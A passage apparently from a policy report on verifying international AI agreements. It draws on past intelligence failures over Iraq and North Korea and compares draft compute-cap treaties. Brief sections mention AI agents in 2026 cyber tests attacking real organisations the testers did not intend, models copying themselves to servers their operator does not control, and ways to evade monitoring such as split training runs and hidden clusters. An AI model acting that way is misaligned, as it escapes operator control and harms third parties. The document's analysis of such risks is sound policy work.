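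These visits resolved the accusation about Kumchang-ri, but critics still worried that the site could be converted later. A North Korean defector also claimed that the tunnels carried exhaust from a uranium plant about 30 kilometres away, which sounds unlikely and has never been confirmed. The larger uncertainty was about the rest of the country. Six months after the first visit, the North Korea Advisory Group's *Report to The Speaker* (1999), by nine Republican members of Congress, cited an estimate of 8,000 underground structures in North Korea and warned of efforts to acquire uranium enrichment technology. That warning proved sound when North Korea showed visiting American scientists a working enrichment plant at Yongbyon in 2010.

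### Aluminium tubes for rockets

In 2001 American intelligence learned that Iraq was trying to buy tens of thousands of high-strength aluminium tubes, and obtained samples from a shipment seized abroad. The CIA thought the tubes were for centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. The Department of Energy, which had the government's main nuclear expertise, thought they were more likely for small artillery rockets.

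Every agency agreed that the tubes *could* work in a centrifuge. The WMD Commission found that this agreement led many analysts to treat the tubes as evidence of a nuclear programme. In October 2002 a National Intelligence Estimate, which sets out the combined judgement of US intelligence agencies, concluded that Iraq had restarted its nuclear weapons programme. The Energy Department disagreed about the tubes but accepted the conclusion based on other, very thin evidence. The State Department's intelligence bureau disagreed about the tubes and the conclusion.

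The rocket explanation was easy to check. Iraq had told international inspectors in 1996 about 81-millimetre rockets that used tubes of the same alloy and exactly the same dimensions. The army's rocket experts did not know those dimensions, although the Energy Department had published them in August 2001. In September 2002 the CIA turned down a request from one of its officers to obtain the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied. The agency considered them unnecessary because it had already decided that the tubes were for centrifuges.

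The number of tubes was also wrong for a bomb programme. The Oak Ridge laboratory estimated that Iraq would have needed 10,000 to 14,000 centrifuges of this poor design to make enough uranium for one bomb a year. Iraq was seeking enough tubes for 100,000 to 150,000, more centrifuges than any country building its first bombs had ever run. Rockets were a simpler explanation, since an army fires them in large numbers.

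The analysts' one remaining credible argument was that the tubes met tighter standards than rockets seemed to need. According to Brookings' *Technical Difficulties*, engineers outside the CIA answered that inexperienced designers who copy a foreign rocket may demand unnecessary precision because they don't know which details matter. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched Iraq after the invasion, reached a similar conclusion. It found that Iraqi engineers had tightened the specifications to fix inaccurate rockets and to satisfy a demanding boss. The group found no sign of a centrifuge programme after 1991.

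This evidence came after the war had begun, but the main facts were available earlier. In March 2003, the month the invasion began, IAEA head Mohamed ElBaradei reported that there was no evidence Iraq wanted the tubes for anything but rockets, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures*.

Whether politics affected the assessments remains in dispute. Carnegie Endowment's *Intelligence Failures* (2004) argues that the sudden change from earlier estimates to the October 2002 one suggests undue influence but does not prove it. The WMD Commission found no political pressure and blamed poor analysis. But its report quotes an Energy Department analyst who said that his department "didn't want to come out before the war" and say Iraq was not rebuilding its programme. He also denied any pressure, which suggests that analysts can shade a judgement without being ordered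 to.

### The trailers that made hydrogen

The same estimate stated with high confidence that Iraq had biological weapons, largely because analysts believed Iraq was making them in mobile laboratories. Nearly all the information about these laboratories came from an Iraqi chemical engineer, code-named Curveball, who had sought asylum abroad. A foreign intelligence service questioned him and refused to let American officers do so. Between January 2000 and September 2001, the US Defense Department circulated almost 100 reports based on his account without trying to check who he was or what he could have seen.

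Three other sources seemed to confirm Curveball's story, but each had supplied only one report. American officials had already identified one source as a fabricator, but his report stayed in use because nobody had withdrawn it. Another took back his account after the war. Satellite images showed a wall across the route that Curveball said the trailers took, but analysts suggested that Iraq might have put up a temporary wall as a deception.

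Some CIA officers doubted Curveball before the war. One had heard from the foreign intelligence service's representative that he might be a fabricator. Secretary of State Colin Powell did not hear of these doubts before he presented the mobile laboratories to the UN Security Council in February 2003.

In spring 2003, coalition forces captured two trailers in Iraq. In May the CIA called them probable mobile biological weapons plants, and the informant Curveball said that some parts resembled what he had described. After examining the trailers exhaustively, the Iraq Survey Group concluded that Iraq had almost certainly built them only to generate hydrogen. The CIA formally withdrew Curveball's reports in May 2004, but his claims about mobile weapons plants had already helped to justify the war.

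### Why observers went wrong

Most of these errors had more than one cause. The kinds of evidence that misled analysts in one case were often useful in another.

| Cause | Where it misled observers | What made a difference |
|---|---|---|
| One strong sign taken as proof | Al-Shifa's soil; the aluminium tubes | At Al Hakam, inspectors compared the sign with civilian needs |
| Expectations set by an earlier error | The tubes; the trailers | The IAEA compared the tubes with Iraq's known rockets |
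| Deliberate cover | Sverdlovsk; Biopreparat; Al Hakam | Tissue samples, a map of victims and foreign sales records lay outside the state's control |
| Reliance on defectors | The trailers | Visitors went to the sites that Pasechnik had described |

The second cause may be the hardest to guard against, because the analysts were trying to learn from experience. After 1991 they knew Iraq had hidden large weapons programmes from them. According to the WMD Commission, their reasonable suspicion that it was still doing so became a presumption. They then took evidence for weapons as confirmation and evidence against them as proof of Iraqi deception. When Iraq truthfully said the tubes were for rockets, the CIA called this a cover story.

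A duty to explain anomalies, like the one proposed for AI data centres, would fail in the same way if no explanation could satisfy the accuser. Inspectors and the accused state would have to agree beforehand on what counts as an adequate explanation. For the tubes, it could have been a match with the rockets Iraq declared in 1996.

Material accounting worked at Al Hakam but later contributed to the false accusations. In 1991 Saddam Hussein had ordered Kamil to destroy the biological weapons secretly. Iraq could never fully show what had happened to them, and American analysts treated the gap as a sign of hidden stocks. A state that secretly destroys illegal weapons may find it almost as hard to prove its innocence as one that kept them.

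### What could carry over to AI

Chip sales and power records are the closest parallels to growth medium. Suppose a country declares a data centre with 5,000 AI chips, but manufacturers' records show it received 20,000. If each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts including cooling, the declared chips would draw 7 megawatts. A substation supplying 28 megawatts would suggest the other 15,000 are running there too. The two records come from different companies, so the operator could not easily falsify both.

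The analogy works well for finding undeclared chips but poorly for determining their use. The growth medium was strong evidence against Iraq because its hospitals needed so little of it, whereas lawful demand for computing has no obvious limit. Accusers should also check whether the quantity fits the prohibited purpose, which the CIA failed to do with the tubes. For example, an order for 20,000 chips would be weak evidence of a targeting model that requires only 200.

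AI has no known equivalent of a soil sample that would show what a model was trained for, because training leaves no chemical trace on a chip. The nearest substitutes are files, such as training logs or data sets. Only one government ever had the soil sample from Al-Shifa, but inspectors can give each side an identical copy of a file and record its digital fingerprint, so that both test the same evidence.

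But files are easier to fake than soil samples. Before the Iraq war, the CIA relied on reports of a uranium deal between Iraq and Niger that came from forged documents. IAEA experts quickly spotted the forgery because the documents contained misspelled words and an agreement that cited an out-of-date law. One document gave the date of a meeting as Wednesday 7 July 2000, but that day was a Friday. An AI model could help a forger avoid such mistakes, so inspectors would need to test a training log by re-running part of the training it records. A rival could also frame a company by planting files on its servers.

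The visits to Kumchang-ri are an even weaker model for AI. The first inspection came about five months after the talks of December 1998, and the tunnels couldn't be moved in that time. The company in the hypothetical data centre could fine-tune its cyber-attack model and delete the files within days, so inspectors would learn far less from an empty server than from an empty tunnel. Measuring the building would not help either, because a data centre that suits a chatbot also suits a prohibited model of the same size.

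Deletion would also cause trouble for honest developers. A company that destroyed a newly banned model without witnesses would be in much the same position as Iraq after 1991. The company could prove that it had once had the model but not that it had kept no copy. Inspectors could reduce suspicion, though not remove it, by watching the deletion and recording which machines had held the weights.

Whistleblowers may offer the closest parallel, since Pasechnik and Curveball were both insiders reporting on secret work. Pasechnik had run one of the institutes he described, and visitors could compare his account with real laboratories. American analysts could not check Curveball's account this way before the war. An AI inspectorate would need to question an informant directly, find out what the person could have seen, count a hundred reports from one informant as one source, and withdraw discredited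 reports. Even a truthful engineer might describe a model that no longer existed by the time inspectors reached the site, whereas the test chambers in Leningrad were still standing more than a year after Pasechnik defected.

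## Whether any AI activity is prohibited on its face

The mistakes over Al-Shifa and the aluminium tubes began with objects that had more than one possible use. An AI agreement would be easier to enforce if some violations were not ambiguous in this way. An activity is prohibited on its face if someone can recognise it as a violation from its observable features alone, without asking what it is for. It must pass a purpose test (it has no credible permitted purpose) and an observation test (someone can observe the features that show it is a violation).

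Some acts are wrong in themselves. Murdering civilians as part of a systematic attack is a crime against humanity under the 1998 Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court, but people knew it was wrong without the statute. Other acts are unlawful only because a rule sets a limit. The START treaty of 1991 barred the United States and the Soviet Union from deploying more than 6,000 nuclear warheads each, though a warhead over the limit would have worked exactly like one under it.

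A bright line of this kind passes the purpose test because the rule makes no exceptions for purpose. Its drafters still have to choose a line whose crossing others can observe.

### Weapons design and nuclear launch

A model built only to design chemical or biological weapons comes close to being prohibited on its face under the purpose test. No drug company wants a molecule that kills quickly, lingers in the air and resists antidotes. The one innocent explanation is defensive research, which a government could claim more credibly if it had declared the work under an exemption.

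From outside the building, a model built for prohibited work looks like any other job on a few chips. An inspector with access to its files could see much more, such as code for a scoring rule that rewards toxicity, like the one in the 2022 drug-discovery experiment. A general chatbot contains no such rule, so a careful violator would prefer to use a chatbot.

Few people would defend letting AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. A government might argue that automatic retaliation deters an enemy from trying to kill its leaders. The Soviet Union built Perimeter, a partly automated system, for that reason, but even then officers in a bunker would reportedly have made the final decision.

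It would be very hard for outsiders to observe whether a state had handed its nuclear launch decision to AI. No government is likely to let foreign inspectors examine the computers used to command its nuclear forces. Even if inspectors visited the control room and saw an officer at every console, they might not learn whether the officers ever overrule the software.

### The EU ban on sexual imagery

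Since 2 December 2026, the European Union has banned two kinds of AI system outright. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added them to the AI Act's list of prohibited practices. One makes realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent, and the other makes child sexual abuse material. A company that breaks either ban risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026).

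A system is not banned merely because it can make such material. According to William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026), a company may not put a system on the market if making the material is the system's intended purpose. It also may not do so if the system's design makes such output reasonably foreseeable and reproducible without significant technical changes, and the company lacks adequate safeguards to prevent it and correct reported misuse. These safeguards must reflect the state of the art, with examples including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its output and detecting abuse.

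An app advertised as a way to undress people in photographs clearly falls into the first situation. Anyone can read the advertisement, and a regulator can test the app on a photograph of a consenting colleague. A general image generator falls into the second situation, where the regulator has to judge whether the safeguards are good enough, and two experts who examine the same system could disagree.

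The ban on intimate imagery doesn't cover a picture that the person in it freely and explicitly agreed to, and a regulator can't tell from the picture whether they did. The regulator would have to ask the person, or check whether the app ever asks for consent.

Of all the candidates, a system specialised in making child sexual abuse material comes closest to being prohibited on its face without a new rule, because consent is irrelevant and the material was already criminal. Even this ban has an exception. Mondaq's *Council Of The EU Gives AI Omnibus Final Green Light* describes a "without right" defence under national law, and the EU directive behind that phrase gives police work and medical or scientific purposes as examples of what the defence can cover. Some such exception is necessary, because a regulator who tests whether a system makes illegal images may produce them.

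### AI that copies or improves itself

Cloud software routinely starts more copies of a model when demand rises and shuts them down at night, often without a person approving each one. A model that copied itself to servers its operator doesn't control would alarm almost anyone, but an outsider who watched 400 gigabytes leave a data centre couldn't tell this from a backup or a theft. Only the operator's own logs would show that no person had ordered the transfer.

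The purpose test also works poorly for self-replication, because the developer may not have intended the system to copy itself. In the cyber tests of 2026, AI agents attacked real organisations although the testers had not wanted them to. In such cases, a treaty would do better to require developers to prevent unauthorised copying than to make legality depend on the purpose of the copying.

AI that improves AI without human direction has the obvious permitted purpose of making better products more cheaply. Human direction is also a matter of degree. An engineer who approves 300 changes a day to a training program probably isn't reading them, but the records would contain a human signature for each one.

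A rule can restrict research regardless of whether a person or a model had the idea. One example is *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the companion website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about the dangers of superintelligence. Under this draft, an international agency would classify work that makes leading models more capable or cheaper to develop as either controlled or banned. Inspectors would still have to find out about the idea, which may exist only in someone's notebook.

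### Offences that a rule creates

Training above a compute cap, running an undeclared cluster and turning inspectors away are violations only under an agreement. Without one, a company may train a model of any size and keep its chips private.

Once the rule exists, inspectors can check an activity against a numerical limit or a register. If they find 1,000 chips in an unregistered warehouse, they can identify a violation without knowing what the chips were used for. A refusal to let inspectors in is even easier to identify, because they witness it themselves.

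Less direct obstruction is harder to classify. The hosts at one Biopreparat site cited quarantine rules to keep visitors out of some laboratories, and such rules are sometimes genuine. The superintelligence draft also forbids "deliberate concealment measures" against satellites and other remote monitoring. The word "deliberate" makes the ban depend on purpose again, because an ordinary data centre roof also hides chips. The 1972 treaty on anti-missile defences used the same phrase, but added that neither side had to change its existing construction practices.

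| Activity | Credible permitted purpose? | What an observer could see | Prohibited on its face? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model specialised in designing chemical or biological weapons | Only declared defensive work | Little from outside; the scoring rule and training data from inside | Yes, to someone with the files |
| AI deciding on nuclear launch | Hardly any | Almost nothing before a launch | No |
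| Generator specialised in child sexual abuse material | Hardly any | Advertising and output | Yes |
| Generator of intimate images | Yes, with consent | Output, but not consent | Only if the seller advertises the abuse |
| Autonomous self-replication | Routine copying looks the same | File transfers; the missing order only in logs | No |
| AI improving AI without human direction | Yes, better products | Internal records of who approved what | No |
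| Training above a compute cap | None, once a rule exists | Chip counts, running times, power draw | Yes, at a monitored site |
| Undeclared large cluster | None, once a rule exists | Chips missing from the register | Yes, once someone finds it |
| Obstructing inspectors | None for a flat refusal; some excuses for delay | The refusal itself | Yes, for a flat refusal |

### Three draft treaties

Researchers have drafted several treaties that depend on such lines. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposes a ban on AI systems that take more than 10²⁴ FLOP to develop, whether for civilian or military work. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews the proposals of the previous two years and puts forward a conditional treaty, under which crossing the threshold leads to audits instead of a ban. The superintelligence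 draft is the strictest of the three.

| | 2023 compute cap | 2025 conditional treaty | Superintelligence draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10²⁴ FLOP | No figure; national AI safety institutes would set it | 10²⁴ FLOP for any training run; 10²³ for further training of an existing model |
| Above it | Ban on development, possession and use | Audits; governments pause development if the risk is unacceptable | Ban, unless the agency's council grants an exception |
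| Below it | Regulation from 10²¹ FLOP | No audits | Report before training from 10²² FLOP; no oversight below that |
| Hardware | Governments report large concentrations of chips | Cloud companies report customers' use; inspections of sites | Register and constant monitoring of clusters above 16 H100-equivalents |
| Research | No separate limits | No separate limits | Controls or bans on better training methods and AI chips |
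| Changing the threshold | Review at least once a year | The institutes revise it | The agency's head can act at once, for 30 days |

The superintelligence draft defines its target as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. Because nobody could safely wait to observe that capability, the draft adds a presumption that any unauthorised development over its limits aims at superintelligence. The presumption would cover a company that trained a translation model over the limits without authorisation, and the draft doesn't specify how the company could rebut it.

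That is a severe way to remove the question of purpose, because the draft lets governments sabotage or bomb AI hardware as a last resort to stop a project. Except in an emergency, they would try measures such as sanctions first, and an accused government would have five days to answer a formal concern. A mistake about who had broken the rules could still start a war.

Under the draft, a government must give the agency the code and supervised access to all the data before starting a training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. If the agency doesn't reply within 30 days, the run may go ahead, though the agency can extend this deadline. Governments have 120 days to gather their larger clusters into declared sites and list the chips. They must then update the list every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips count as working until the agency certifies that they have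 been destroyed. If the agency can't tell what a cluster is doing, the cluster must be switched off.

A majority of the agency's council can order an inspection of a suspected hidden site, and the host government must open the site within 24 hours. Meanwhile, officials may search people and vehicles that leave. That deadline is much shorter than the chemical treaty's five days, but it still leaves enough time to delete a model.

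The research limits would be the hardest to enforce. They also cover training methods for consumer hardware and approaches to AI beyond machine learning, and nobody could fund, teach or publish banned work. To check compliance, the agency could interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. The draft cites David Luan, who ran Amazon's research laboratory for general AI. In 2025 he said he would trust fewer than 150 people with a huge computing budget to build a leading model. An agency could plausibly keep track of 150 people, but they would not include a clever student who found a cheaper way to train models. The draft includes a channel for reporting such discoveries.

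### Why the numbers differ

Scholefield and colleagues list thresholds for regulation in proposed international agreements that range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a factor of ten thousand. Some of the spread reflects differences in the rules that would apply above the threshold, since a reporting duty can start lower than a ban. But it also suggests that there is no natural place to set the threshold.

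Two compute caps with the same number can allow different amounts of training, depending on how they count operations. Miotti counts operations on 32-bit numbers, but developers now do most training with 16-bit or shorter numbers, and Miotti doesn't explain how to convert between them. If two 16-bit operations counted as one 32-bit operation, a developer could do twice as much work under the same cap. The superintelligence draft settles this by converting everything to 16-bit operations, or counting the raw total if that is higher.

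Scholefield and colleagues call compute thresholds necessary but imperfect. They also find problems with each alternative. Nobody has a standard way to measure the quality of training data, for example, and a model's abilities are hard to predict before training.

The conditional treaty uses compute only as a first filter. After that, the criterion is whether a model poses an unacceptable risk, which fits the danger better but can't be measured directly. Small changes in the wording of a test can reportedly change a model's results greatly. The researcher Luca Righetti also argues that a model that fails a test for a dangerous ability is probably safe, while one that passes isn't necessarily dangerous. The clear violations of the treaty would therefore be refusing an audit and ignoring an order to pause, though whether the order was justified would remain open to dispute.

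### What the lines catch and miss

Three of the four models in the invented data centre show how the superintelligence draft would work. The commercial chatbot is harmless, but at 10²⁶ FLOP it exceeds the cap a hundredfold. The protein model is exactly at the cap, so the company could train it after reporting it. The targeting model, at 10²² FLOP, is at the bottom of the reporting range, so the company could avoid reporting it by cutting the training run by 1%.

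The lower limit for further training prohibits the cyber-attack model, which took ten times the permitted 10²³ FLOP. This is an advantage over a single cap, because it stops a developer from spending another 10²⁴ FLOP on an existing chatbot. But the limit applies to each run, so the draft, read literally, would let the company split the same work into 101 runs of just under 10²² FLOP, each lasting about 21 minutes, without reporting any of them. The agency would see a day and a half of almost continuous training on its monitors and would probably treat the pieces as one run, but the treaty text ought to state that they count as one.

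Miotti's version avoids that gap because it counts all the compute that went into a system, but it creates a different problem by also banning possession. The 70-billion-parameter model in the earlier cost example took 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so everyone who had downloaded a model like it would be in breach. Training at a large data centre is fairly easy to observe, but a file on a disk is harder to detect. The superintelligence draft's caps restrict only new training.

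Conversions that use little compute are harder to catch. In the earlier example, the army used 4.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP to fine-tune an existing model, which the superintelligence draft would allow without oversight. Miotti's draft would ban the army's model because the model it started from is already over the cap, but inspectors would see almost no sign of such a small job. The conditional treaty lets the safety institutes decide how to count compute, so it might or might not cover the conversion.

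The superintelligence draft's rule on clusters partly closes its gap. Anyone could keep up to 16 H100s undeclared, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. At the working speed assumed for the invented data centre, these chips would take 18 days to train the targeting model, six months to reach the limit on further training and almost five years to reach the main cap. A violator who stayed under the cluster threshold could therefore make small military models but not a leading chatbot.

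Such a low threshold has drawbacks. In total processing performance, it is about one forty-seventh of the amount that triggers the American rule on renting chips to Chinese companies. A university with three ordinary eight-chip servers in one building would have to move them to a declared site, and the draft explicitly covers every supercomputer, including those used to forecast the weather. Small clusters are also hard to find. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, seventeen chips draw about 24 kilowatts, roughly as much as two home chargers for electric cars. Although the rule would define violations exactly, a careful violator could still hide a prohibited cluster in an office.

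### Human control of military decisions

The United States and China have discussed banning certain conduct rather than a type of system. Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, and the next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" ("SI", or super intelligence, means AI here). He also said that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions" and that no major operation should start without a human, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

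China's published account is vaguer. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi said the two countries should ensure AI always remains under human control, but it doesn't mention military decisions. On the same day, the United States, China and Russia jointly declared that a nuclear war must never be fought. *«Ένας πυρηνικός πόλεμος δεν πρέπει να διεξαχθεί»* (2026), from the Greek news site Newsbomb, notes that the declaration leaves AI out. By contrast, the White House put in writing Presidents Biden and Xi's November 2024 affirmation that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

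Bessent's versions would treat the same attack differently. Suppose an officer orders 500 drones to attack an airfield, and the software chooses every target without human input. Bessent's narrowest version would allow this because a human launched the operation, but a version requiring humans to take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes would prohibit it. TechRadar points out that the governments still have to decide which operations count as major and how much human participation is enough. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

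Several kinds of evidence could suggest a breach:

- Command records would show who approved an attack and when. If one officer approved 600 targets in an hour, the officer had six seconds for each.
- A very fast response could rule out human approval at the time, although ships' defensive guns have fired automatically for decades and few people would call that a major operation.
- Wreckage from a captured drone might contain software that keeps choosing targets after the radio link fails.
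- A contract or training manual might describe a mode that needs no operator.
- An insider could testify that commanders never questioned the machine.

Most of this evidence belongs to the accused government, which could withhold or forge it. Most of the rest would appear after an attack. An honest government would also struggle to prove its innocence without opening its command systems to a rival.

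The hardest breach to prove may be one in which an officer approves every machine recommendation without thinking about it, because the officer's signature would look the same if each one had been considered. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations unless governments define which decisions humans must make.

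The understanding could still have some effect, because each president can order his own forces to follow it. But it is a very weak arms-control rule. Unless the two governments write it down, they could honestly disagree about what they promised.

### Do any violations show without a rule?

The table can be read as showing that only offences created by a rule are visible on their face. This is partly because drafters can choose a limit that is easy to measure, such as a chip count, whereas the danger in an AI system usually depends on how people use it. Handing a nuclear launch to AI may be the worst act in the table, yet it is among the least visible. On this view, negotiators should agree on numerical limits, declarations and access instead of looking for features that mark a model as dangerous.

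The other conclusion is that a few specialised systems are prohibited on their face without any new rule. Someone can recognise a program that rewards lethality from its code, or a generator of child abuse images from its advertisement, without a compute cap. Criminal law and the weapons treaties already forbid the ends these systems serve. Supporters of this view can also object that a cap doesn't protect anyone from a dangerous model that stays below it.

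The disagreement is largely about who is observing. Sellers of abusive image generators need customers, so they have to reveal what their product does. A secret weapons programme needs no customers and can use a general model instead. Inspectors under an agreement between rival governments would seldom see the other side's files, so offences created by rule are much more useful for such an agreement.

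The specialised systems would matter most if a leak or a defector provided the files. A government caught with a model that designs poisons to defeat antidotes could not plausibly call it a commercial product. It would have to claim that the work was defensive, and inspectors could check whether the government had declared the project before it was discovered.
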